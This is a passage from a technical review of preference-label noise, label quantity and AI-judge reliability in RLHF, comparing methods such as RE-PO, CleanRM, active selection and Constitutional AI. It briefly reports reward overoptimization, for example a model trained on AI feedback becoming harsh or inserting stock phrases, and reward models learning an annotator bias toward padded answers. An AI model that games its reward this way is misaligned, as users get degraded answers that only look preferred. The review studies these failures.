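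However, this loss makes training less stable. For any single label, it falls without limit as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so a model that memorizes its training pairs can widen that gap indefinitely. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies random variation, by a factor of 5 when ε is 40%.

A third loss applies the flip rate to the predicted probability instead:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)]

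The table shows how strongly one label pulls the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with ε at 20%.

| Loss | Chosen answer 4 points ahead | Chosen answer 1 point ahead | Chosen answer 4 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Known-rate correction | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Flip rate inside the probability | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

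Under the first three losses, a label that contradicts the model's scores has the strongest effect on training. Under the last one, it has almost no effect, which helps when the label is wrong and hurts when it is right.

Xu and colleagues tested DPO versions of smoothing and the known-rate correction on their content-dependent flips. On HH_Golden with 10% of labels flipped, plain DPO won 34.1% of comparisons with its starting model, while smoothing won 57.0% and the correction won 82.8%. Without added flips, the correction did worst of the three, at 77.3%. On UltraFeedback with 10% flipped, smoothing won 67.8% and the correction won 56.7%. Both methods assume the same flip rate for every pair, but content-dependent flips are more likely for some pairs than for others.

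### Estimating how reliable each label is

The flip rate is seldom known, and annotators differ. RE-PO, a method from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimates each annotator's reliability while it trains the policy. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability p, and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)]

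For an annotator who is 90% reliable, w is 96% if the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, 50% if it gives that choice 10%, and 16% if it gives it 2%. RE-PO then trains with label smoothing, using 1 − w as each label's ε, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average of their w values. Under DPO, this fits the same formula as the last loss in the table, with a flip rate for each annotator.

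Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. RE-PO improved the scores of all four training algorithms they tried on both base models. After correcting for answer length, the largest gain was 7.0 points, from 28.5% to 35.5%, for DPO on Mistral-7B. That result depended on the initial reliability value, which was 90%. With 55%, 75% or 99%, the score was about 31%.

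The main tests added no errors to the labels. Their datasets didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, which identifies 227 annotators. In a separate test with deliberately flipped labels, RE-PO's reliability estimates stayed close to the true values. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could trust wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

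RGPO, from Huang and colleagues, works on pairs with several labels. It first uses the Dawid–Skene method to infer a preference for each pair and drops the pairs it infers to be ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = ½ × [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

H measures how evenly the votes split, counting reliable annotators more heavily. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. λ sets how sharply the weights differ. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.50, so the weighting is mild.

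Most of RGPO's improvement comes from its first step, the reliability estimates. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3% with RGPO. Removing the weights lowered RGPO's score to 37.5%, and removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, a simpler filter that dropped labels the annotators had marked as unsure achieved about half of RGPO's gain.

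Huang and colleagues also tested RGPO on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify annotators. They used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity, so the resulting reliabilities may not describe any actual person.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, uses the last loss in the table with a separate flip rate for each pair. It predicts that rate from features such as answer length, the same kinds of feature that the researchers used to choose which labels to flip. With 40% of HH_Golden labels flipped, the policy trained with FA-DPO won 78.6% of comparisons with its starting model, while the one trained with plain DPO won 26.9%.

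This test suited FA-DPO because the flips followed a regular pattern that the method could detect. With no flips added to UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's ranking accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but its win rate was no better than DPO's.

FA-DPO also cannot directly represent a preference for long answers. It uses the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. So it can learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that those mistakes favor the longer answer.

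SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, drops labels during training if they conflict with the labels and scores of similar answers. The developer sets the share of labels to keep. In tests, the best share was roughly one minus the fraction of labels that had been flipped, which was known because the flips were simulated.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Error rates generally cannot be worked out from the noisy labels alone, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out. Their method therefore uses a small set of trusted labels, for example from experts. It works on single answers marked good or bad, and it estimates two error rates for each one: μ, the chance that a good answer is marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad answer is marked good. It then replaces each mark r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

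corrected mark = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 10% and ν is 30%, a "good" mark becomes 1.17 and a "bad" mark becomes −0.50. A truly good answer is marked "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time, so its average value is 1. A truly bad answer averages 0.

CleanRM finds the rates by adjusting them until the corrected marks resemble the trusted ones on similar text. It measures this resemblance with *optimal transport*, the smallest total change needed to turn one set of examples into the other. Finally, it trains the reward model with a two-rate version of the known-rate correction.

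In the tests, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels unchanged as the trusted set and flipped others at rates that varied with the answer. On HelpSteer, CleanRM explained 34% of the variation in the test labels when it estimated a separate flip rate for each answer, but only 10% when it used a single rate for all answers. The corrected reward models also produced safer policies. With Qwen3-8B, the safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 0.665 to 0.794.

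The table compares one result for each method with ordinary training. R² is the share of variation in the test labels that the reward model explains, and it is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | Errors in the test | Measure | Ordinary | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Existing, in MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
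| RGPO | Existing, in MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| FA-DPO | Simulated by content, 40% flipped | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| SelectiveRM | Simulated flips | R² on HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.308 |
| CleanRM | Simulated by content | R² on HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.343 |

The gains are smaller when the errors were already in the data than when they were simulated. Simulated errors follow a rule that a method can learn, and researchers know the right answer when they choose the settings. The RE-PO and RGPO results, by contrast, rely on a language model's judgments.

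Trusted labels also take work to collect. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, a 5% trusted set requires 5,000 careful judgments. CleanRM's gains leveled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. The method does not yet handle comparisons between two answers, the usual form of preference label.

### Errors that most labels share

Cleaning and corrected losses both assume that each pair has one true preference and that the labels, or the models checking them, are usually right about it. A widespread bias breaks the second assumption. Suppose that when the worse answer is padded, 70% of annotators choose it. Reward models trained on their labels will learn to prefer padding, so the 30% of labels that are correct will look like errors. Removing them would leave only wrong labels on these pairs.

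A corrected loss also strengthens the bias. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the correction turns a 70% preference into (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 83%, and raises the padded answer's lead from 0.85 points to 1.61. Methods that estimate annotator reliability would give lower scores to the annotators who resisted the padding. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SelectiveRM, which relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones.

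Public reward models can guard against the annotators' bias only if they haven't learned it from other people's labels. Trusted labels are a better safeguard if the people who give them judge differently from the original annotators and see enough padded answers. The CleanRM experiments did not test this, because the trusted labels came from the same datasets as the rest and would contain the same biases.

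### Deleting real disagreement

The same arithmetic applies when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 70% of people sincerely prefer a detailed answer and 30% a short one. A correction that assumes 20% of labels were flipped would turn this 70–30 split into 83–17. A filter that removed half of the minority's labels would produce 82–18, and flipping those labels instead would produce 85–15. In each case the reward model learns that short answers are much less popular than they are.

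In one example from *CleanRM*, one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy. The paper calls both appropriate and says that neither quality is always more important, but it still treats the practical reply as the true preference. An annotator who values empathy more would therefore count as a source of noise.

RGPO treats many disputed pairs as ties and discards them. On MultiPref, a simple average of the votes produces ties in 12% of pairs, compared with 29% under RGPO. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues see this as removing ambiguous, noisy samples, but Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements in the same two datasets to individual preferences. Dropping a disputed pair favors neither side on that pair, but it leaves the reward model with less evidence about the subjects on which people differ.

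Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, though their benchmark doesn't measure whose labels each method removes. A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can check for this before deleting anything. If one person's flagged labels are scattered across topics and kinds of answer, carelessness is a likely cause, but if that person chose the shorter answer in nearly all of them, they probably have a different taste.

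## How many human labels a pipeline needs and how often

The number of labels a developer needs to collect depends largely on how varied the task is, and published totals range from a few hundred to more than a million. Cleaning and corrected losses can make existing labels more useful.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the robot had only one behavior to learn. Language takes far more comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 for a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. Meta collected more than 1.4 million for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), which had to answer questions on almost any subject.

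| Project | Year | Human comparisons | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip | 2017 | 900 | Collected throughout training |
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | 64,832 | Large batches, with retraining in between |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Anthropic's early assistant | 2022 | 166,353 | Public data, as counted in *Llama 2* |
| Meta's Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | 14 weekly batches |
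| Meta's Llama 3 | 2024 | Total undisclosed | Six rounds of collection and training |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference | 2025 | About 7,000 | Public dataset |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | More than 40,000 | Public dataset |
| Most leading models | 2025–26 | Undisclosed | Balance of human and AI labels also unknown |

These totals are not all in the same unit. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could yield from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments. Counts of the same dataset can also differ. Meta lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarization data, almost three times the number in OpenAI's own paper. The table omits the original HelpSteer because it contains ratings of single answers.

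Little is public about how many human labels current models use. Djuhera and colleagues write that the preference pairs behind most frontier models are undisclosed. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Leading developers may now use many more or far fewer human labels than Meta did in 2023.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

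Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. As labels arrived, Meta trained better reward models and used them to produce five successive versions of the chat model. The newer versions then wrote answers for the annotators to compare.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
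| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta brought in more annotators, who also became faster with practice. The last three batches supplied 45% of all comparisons. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and deliberately collected longer conversations.

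As the chat model improved, its answers became harder to tell apart. Annotators rated a much larger share of pairs as near-ties ("negligibly better" or "unsure") and a smaller share as "significantly better". This makes it hard to compare reward-model accuracy between batches. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness matched 80.7% of labels on "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% on "better" pairs, 60.9% on "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% on near-ties. If the share of "significantly better" pairs fell from 40% to 20%, the share of near-ties rose from 10% to 30%, and the other two groups stayed at 25% each, the same reward model's measured accuracy would drop from about 70% to 65%.

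Meta collected new labels before each round of training because, the Llama 2 paper says, a reward model can quickly become less accurate on answers from a newer policy. The paper cites earlier research for this claim and reports no comparison with a model trained on an equal number of early labels. The labels became more recent and more numerous at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to Llama 2's improvement.

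Meta also found a risk in relying only on recent data. Through the third version, each chat model learned only from the best answers of the version before it, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all previous versions, which it says fixed the problem. Throwing away old preference labels could make a model lose skills in a similar way, though Meta's finding was about model answers, not labels.

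### Why labels go out of date

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive volleys. A program supplied the labels from the game's true score, so annotator error was not the cause. The labels covered only the kinds of play that the policy produced early in training.

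*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more labels on old answers may not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. If the reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere, training finds the best fit for the answers that annotators saw. Once the policy produces different answers, a different fit would be best, and training would not find it even with unlimited labels on the old answers.

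For example, suppose that answers improve as they grow to 300 words and get worse after that. Suppose also that annotators compare only answers of 100 to 300 words, and that the reward model can only add points in proportion to length. The model will learn that longer answers are better, which is true throughout its training data. Collecting more comparisons in that range won't stop it from scoring a 600-word answer above a 300-word one, an error that can lead to overoptimization.

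Stiennon and colleagues observed a similar decline in how often ROUGE matched annotators' preferences. ROUGE is an automatic measure that scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written one. It matched annotators' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the model before preference training, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model after preference training. Their reward models still matched annotators' preferences in 62% of the latter comparisons.

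Labels can also become wrong when the developer changes the rules. Suppose a developer used to have annotators prefer a refusal whenever a user asked about medication doses, and now has them prefer a careful answer. With 900 old labels and 100 new ones, the reward model still learns a 90% preference for refusing. Another 800 new labels would only bring the split to 50–50, so dropping the old labels on that subject is cheaper. Such changes are likely in areas where developers still disagree. RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, leaves several kinds of request out of its safety section because the debate about how models should respond to them is still evolving.

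### Are labels on a model's own answers worth more?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on two kinds of answer pairs. One kind came from an existing dataset of other models' answers, and the model in training wrote the other. The preference model PairRM labeled both. The table shows how much one round of training changed each model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.

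| Model | Score before | Change with other models' answers | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on other models' answers | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already put through preference training, gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers. Zephyr, which had only learned to imitate example answers, gained more from other models' answers at first, but after one round of training on them it gained about four times as much from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers and later needs high-quality ones. If that holds more widely, a developer could start with a public dataset and save new labels for later rounds. But the experiment covers only three small models,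 and both the labels and the final scores came from other models rather than people.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with reinforcement learning, separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy's average score on nine benchmarks was 54.1. Nine reward models built from Tulu models raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they scored higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and were better at choosing the best of 16 answers.

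In this paper's clearest comparison, two reward models used identical labels, the same learning rate and the same number of passes over the data. The one built from Tulu led to a policy score of 60.4, and the one built from Llama led to 54.5. Lambert cites the paper as evidence that on-policy labels matter, but this large difference came from the model that each reward model started from, not from the age of the labels.

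Changing the labels had a smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork dataset, whose prompts differ from those used to train the policy, led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5. This supports labeling the kinds of prompts the policy will face in training, but it doesn't measure how fast labels age. To measure that, researchers would need to hold the prompts, the number of labels and the starting model fixed and vary only which version of the policy wrote the answers.

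### Where returns diminish

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points.

Because the gain per doubling is constant, each additional label adds less than the one before. The first 1.1-point gain required 8,000 extra labels, from 8,000 to 16,000. The same gain from 32,000 to 64,000 required 32,000. If the trend continued, going from 64,832 labels to Llama 2's 1.4 million would take about four and a half doublings and add only 5 points. The trend would probably flatten before then, since one of the larger models was already approaching the accuracy of a single human judge.

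If 20% of the test labels were wrong at random, the true gain from each doubling of the labels would be about 1.8 points instead of 1.1.

Meta found that reward-model accuracy had not levelled off with the labels it had, and took this as a sign that more annotation would help. It argued that, all else equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Malik and colleagues' results cast doubt on that link. Their nine successful Tulu-based reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, yet the policies trained with them all scored within 1.2 points of each other. Policy scores were clearly lower only with much worse reward models. One that scored 42.0 led to a policy score of 56.4, and one that scored 6.1 led to 38.0.

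A developer could therefore keep paying for a more accurate reward model after the policy has stopped benefiting. However, Malik and colleagues varied the training data and settings, not the number of labels as such. Their benchmarks also mostly test skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so better labels might improve tone or judgment without changing the scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues that also found insignificant gains from large increases in preference data, and suggests that the problem may lie in how developers collect and use labels.

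Developers can sometimes get more from the same labels by training on them twice. One of Malik and colleagues' reward models scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2 after one pass over the data, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At a higher learning rate, every additional pass lowered the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no gain from four passes in their earlier experiments, and Meta used only one because more led to overfitting. A second pass is still worth trying before ordering more labels.

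### Choosing the most informative pairs

Many comparisons barely improve a reward model because it can already predict the result. *Active selection* is meant to avoid paying for these. The developer trains several reward models, uses each to predict the label for every candidate pair, and sends annotators the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

Disagreement between reward models is a better guide to which pairs to label than a close score. Suppose three reward models give answer A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred on one pair, and all three give it 50% on another. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. A label on the first pair helps to show which model is right, while one more label on the second would add little because all three models predict that the answers are about equally good.

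Christiano and colleagues used three reward models to estimate uncertainty and chose clips for labeling on that basis. They found that this sometimes did worse than picking pairs at random, and they called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation.

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported a much larger benefit. They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and compared four ways of collecting labels:

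- Offline: collect every label on the starting model's answers, then train.
- Periodic: retrain from the beginning after every 25,600 labels, and collect the next labels on the new policy's answers.
- Online: update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
- Online with active selection: also write 16 answers to each prompt and label the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

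Online training with active selection needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would choose between two different classifications, and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

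Part of the gain came from making online training stable. In earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels in this experiment, and the same model judged the final policies. Its choices included random variation but no fatigue, misunderstanding or change of mind. Pairs that reward models disagree on may also be hard for people, so active selection could send annotators the pairs they are most likely to get wrong. The tenfold saving may therefore be smaller with human labels. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on active selection reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

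Their prediction for larger datasets is much less certain. They fitted each method's win rate over the starting model, w, to the number of labels, n, with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each method. Extending the curves, they expect 1 million actively selected labels to match 1 billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. The offline figure is 5,000 times larger than anything they tested. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. A small error in either curve would change the prediction enormously.

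The method also does not fit the usual vendor contract. With an update every 64 labels, 20,000 labels require more than 300 updates, and annotators must be available each time the policy writes new answers. Weekly delivery from a vendor is closer to the periodic method, which Asghari and colleagues found also beat offline collection, though by less than continuous updating did.

Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone can still waste labels on answers that the policy would never write. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose asking only about differences in score that matter for improving the policy. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than on the order of

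T^((β+1)/(β+2))

where β sets the balance between seeking reward and limiting drift. With β at 1, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. This is a guarantee about the worst case and doesn't predict how many labels the method would save in practice.

### Reusing old labels

A new model rarely requires a completely new dataset. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on labeled summaries of Reddit posts, then tested two of them on summaries of news articles. Without training on any new labels, the larger model agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%).

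Meta trained its reward models on public datasets while it waited for its own labels. It kept using the public datasets afterwards because it saw no sign that they did harm, and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit. It did not report how many fewer new labels it needed as a result.

Malik and colleagues' comparison suggests that developers should reuse labels rather than finished reward models. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model. A developer that changes its base model could therefore train a new reward model, built from the new base, on the old labels. The evidence for reusing old labels this way is limited, because the Tulu dataset in their experiments already included answers from the Tulu model.

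When Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, they found that existing datasets often contain pairs a developer can do without. Leaving those pairs out saves training time but not annotation work, because people or models have already labeled them. A fairer way to measure savings would be to start with an empty dataset and count every label needed to reach a fixed level of quality.

Better methods can also reduce the number of labels needed for a similar task. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the simulated robot a double backflip with 300 comparisons, a third as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a single backflip. The newer reward model could take account of a whole sequence of movements, including how many times the robot had rotated.

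### One-off and recurring needs

A pipeline needs to collect some labels only once. The first set teaches the reward model broad preferences, such as favoring relevant answers over irrelevant ones, and much of that set can come from public data. Labels for a stable task can also remain useful for years.

Other needs recur because a new policy may make mistakes that no earlier model made, new uses bring in subjects that old labels don't cover, and revised rules can reverse old verdicts. A developer therefore has better reasons to collect labels after such changes than on a fixed schedule. The best interval is uncertain, although Asghari and colleagues report that periodic RLHF improves as the interval between updates shortens.

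The number of new labels needed in each round may fall or rise during training. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate at which they asked for labels each time the total training time doubled. On that schedule, every doubling requires the same number of new labels, so labeling slows but never stops. Meta's weekly batches grew 45-fold. Christiano and colleagues' robot kept the same task throughout, while Meta kept adding harder prompts and longer conversations.

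If human labeling stopped, a developer could still train on old labels, use AI feedback, and reward answers that pass a program's checks. The reward model would continue to reflect what people preferred when they last gave labels. Without direct evidence of what people think of newer answers, the developer would find it harder to notice when the reward model no longer matches human judgment.

Checking for that drift takes far fewer labels than training does. Suppose a reward model used to match 70% of human labels but matches only 65% on a new policy's answers. If the 70% figure is precise, about 680 new labels are enough to detect the fall 80% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the new pairs are about as difficult as the old ones.

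No one knows how much is lost when a pipeline stops collecting human labels. The Pong experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it used a simple game and simulated labels. Neither *Llama 2* nor the later studies of language models compare a pipeline that stopped collecting human labels with one that continued over several generations of models.

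## How far AI judgments can replace human labels

Developers who want fewer human labels usually turn to AI feedback, which comes from a language model often called an *AI judge*. Programs can also check some answers directly. Both substitutes still depend on human work, though often of a different kind.

| Substitute | How it produces a judgment | Human work it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with written principles | A model picks the answer that fits a principle better | Writing the principles, testing the results |
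| AI judge that imitates people | A model predicts which answer annotators would choose | A set of human labels to learn from |
| Rubric applied by a model | A model checks an answer against a list of criteria | Writing the criteria, or checking a model's draft |
| Automatic check | A program compares the answer with a key or runs tests | Writing problems, answer keys and tests |

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information, builds two kinds of AI judge that imitate human annotators. Two to six annotators per prompt compared two responses, marked any leaks or omissions, and explained their choice. The first kind of judge is given these annotations when it scores new responses to the same prompt. The second is trained on all the annotations and then scores responses without annotations to refer to. It can therefore score responses to new prompts, but it may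 also copy the annotators' mistakes.

Rubrics suit tasks that have no single right answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, with a short description of each one's significance. Softer criteria cover clarity and engaging language. Experts can write rubrics, but in one method Lambert describes, a language model drafts 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt. A rubric misses any flaw its criteria don't cover. For example, an invented artifact with a plausible description would pass all three hard rules.

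Automatic checks don't rely on a judge's opinion. To teach a model to follow instructions, a developer can ask for a poem about a goldfish twice, once with the rule that every sentence start with "g" and once without. As Lambert explains, the first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. The label is almost certainly right about which poem follows the rule, but it doesn't show which is better.

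### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons

Anthropic made the first well-documented large-scale use of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmful behavior. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, then replaced this with a warning about privacy and the law. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

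In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose between them using one of the principles. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

The AI labels were probabilities instead of plain choices. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for almost every verdict, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6, so the limit greatly reduced the effect of any one label.

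Crowdworkers judged the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison was biased toward AI feedback. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The annotators who supplied the older training labels had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. A fairer test would have used new human labels collected under the new instructions. The result does show a practical advantage of written principles, which a developer can revise without relabeling everything by hand.

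AI feedback did not prevent overoptimization. With too much training, the model became harsh towards users or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to hostile prompts.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained one set of reward models on existing human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a small policy with each reward model and had people evaluate the results.

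| Human evaluation | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two policies, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, so neither was clearly better. But the human labels for both dialogue tasks came from Anthropic's early data, where probably only about two-thirds of labels are right. So the AI judge matched labels that crowdworkers produced quickly, which is an easier standard than careful expert work.

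Lee and colleagues also tried training on AI and human labels together and found no improvement over human labels alone. They suggested other ways of combining the two might work better.

### How well AI judges agree with people

An AI judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often people agree with each other. Several studies therefore measure both kinds of agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and an AI judge decide whether answers broke a given rule. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had people and an AI judge classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts to check AI judges' scores for scientific discovery tasks, and *M-GATE* (2026) collected five-point ratings of multilingual output.

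| Study | Measure | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Kappa, three scores | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.91 |
| *M-GATE* | Correlation | 0.65 | 0.71 |

In these studies the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. For the scientific tasks, the judge column shows agreement with the experts' combined labels, which are easier to match than a single expert's.

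Agreement between AI and human grades was much worse in *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), where two people graded how relevant various skills were to an AI agent's task. The two people agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.965), so the task was clear. Yet the main AI judge disagreed with the human consensus on 108 of 300 items. It gave a lower grade than the consensus on 100 of those, so most of its errors were systematic.

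An AI judge that is as accurate as one annotator may still be less accurate than a group. If annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. A judge that is right 80% of the time can replace one of these annotators, but asking it five times can't replace five of them, because it will mostly repeat the same mistakes.

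*Skywork-Reward-V2* used ordinary preference labels, which none of these tests did. It compared several ways of labeling against its own human-verified labels. Language models working alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%, so the models were 6 points behind on objective questions and 13 points behind on subjective ones. The people who made the reference labels could use search engines and language models, which may have given the AI judges an advantage. Newer models may also do better.

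### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

AI judges often give the same verdict when asked again, but this consistency does not by itself show that their verdicts are good. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of 300 answers written by an even smaller model. Each judge scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

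The Llama and Qwen judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people, at 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, compared with 0.97 between pairs of people. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's almost 10. Both judges are old and weak by 2026 standards, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current judges. But strong models, like people, can give consistent scores that are inaccurate.

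Agreement among several AI judges can be misleading. In *M-GATE*, three AI judges agreed with each other more than three people did (alpha of 0.82 compared with 0.69), but the AI judges correlated less with people (0.65) than with each other (0.83). Language models learn from overlapping data, so a panel of them may share the same tendencies.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Suppose an AI judge overstates how often people prefer the longer of two answers by 5 percentage points. The chance error in a human estimate is about 50/√n points, where n is the number of labels, so 100 human labels would be about as accurate as an unlimited number of AI labels. However, the rule understates the bias in human labels, since annotators have shared biases too.

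Some of the judges' own biases are easy to measure:

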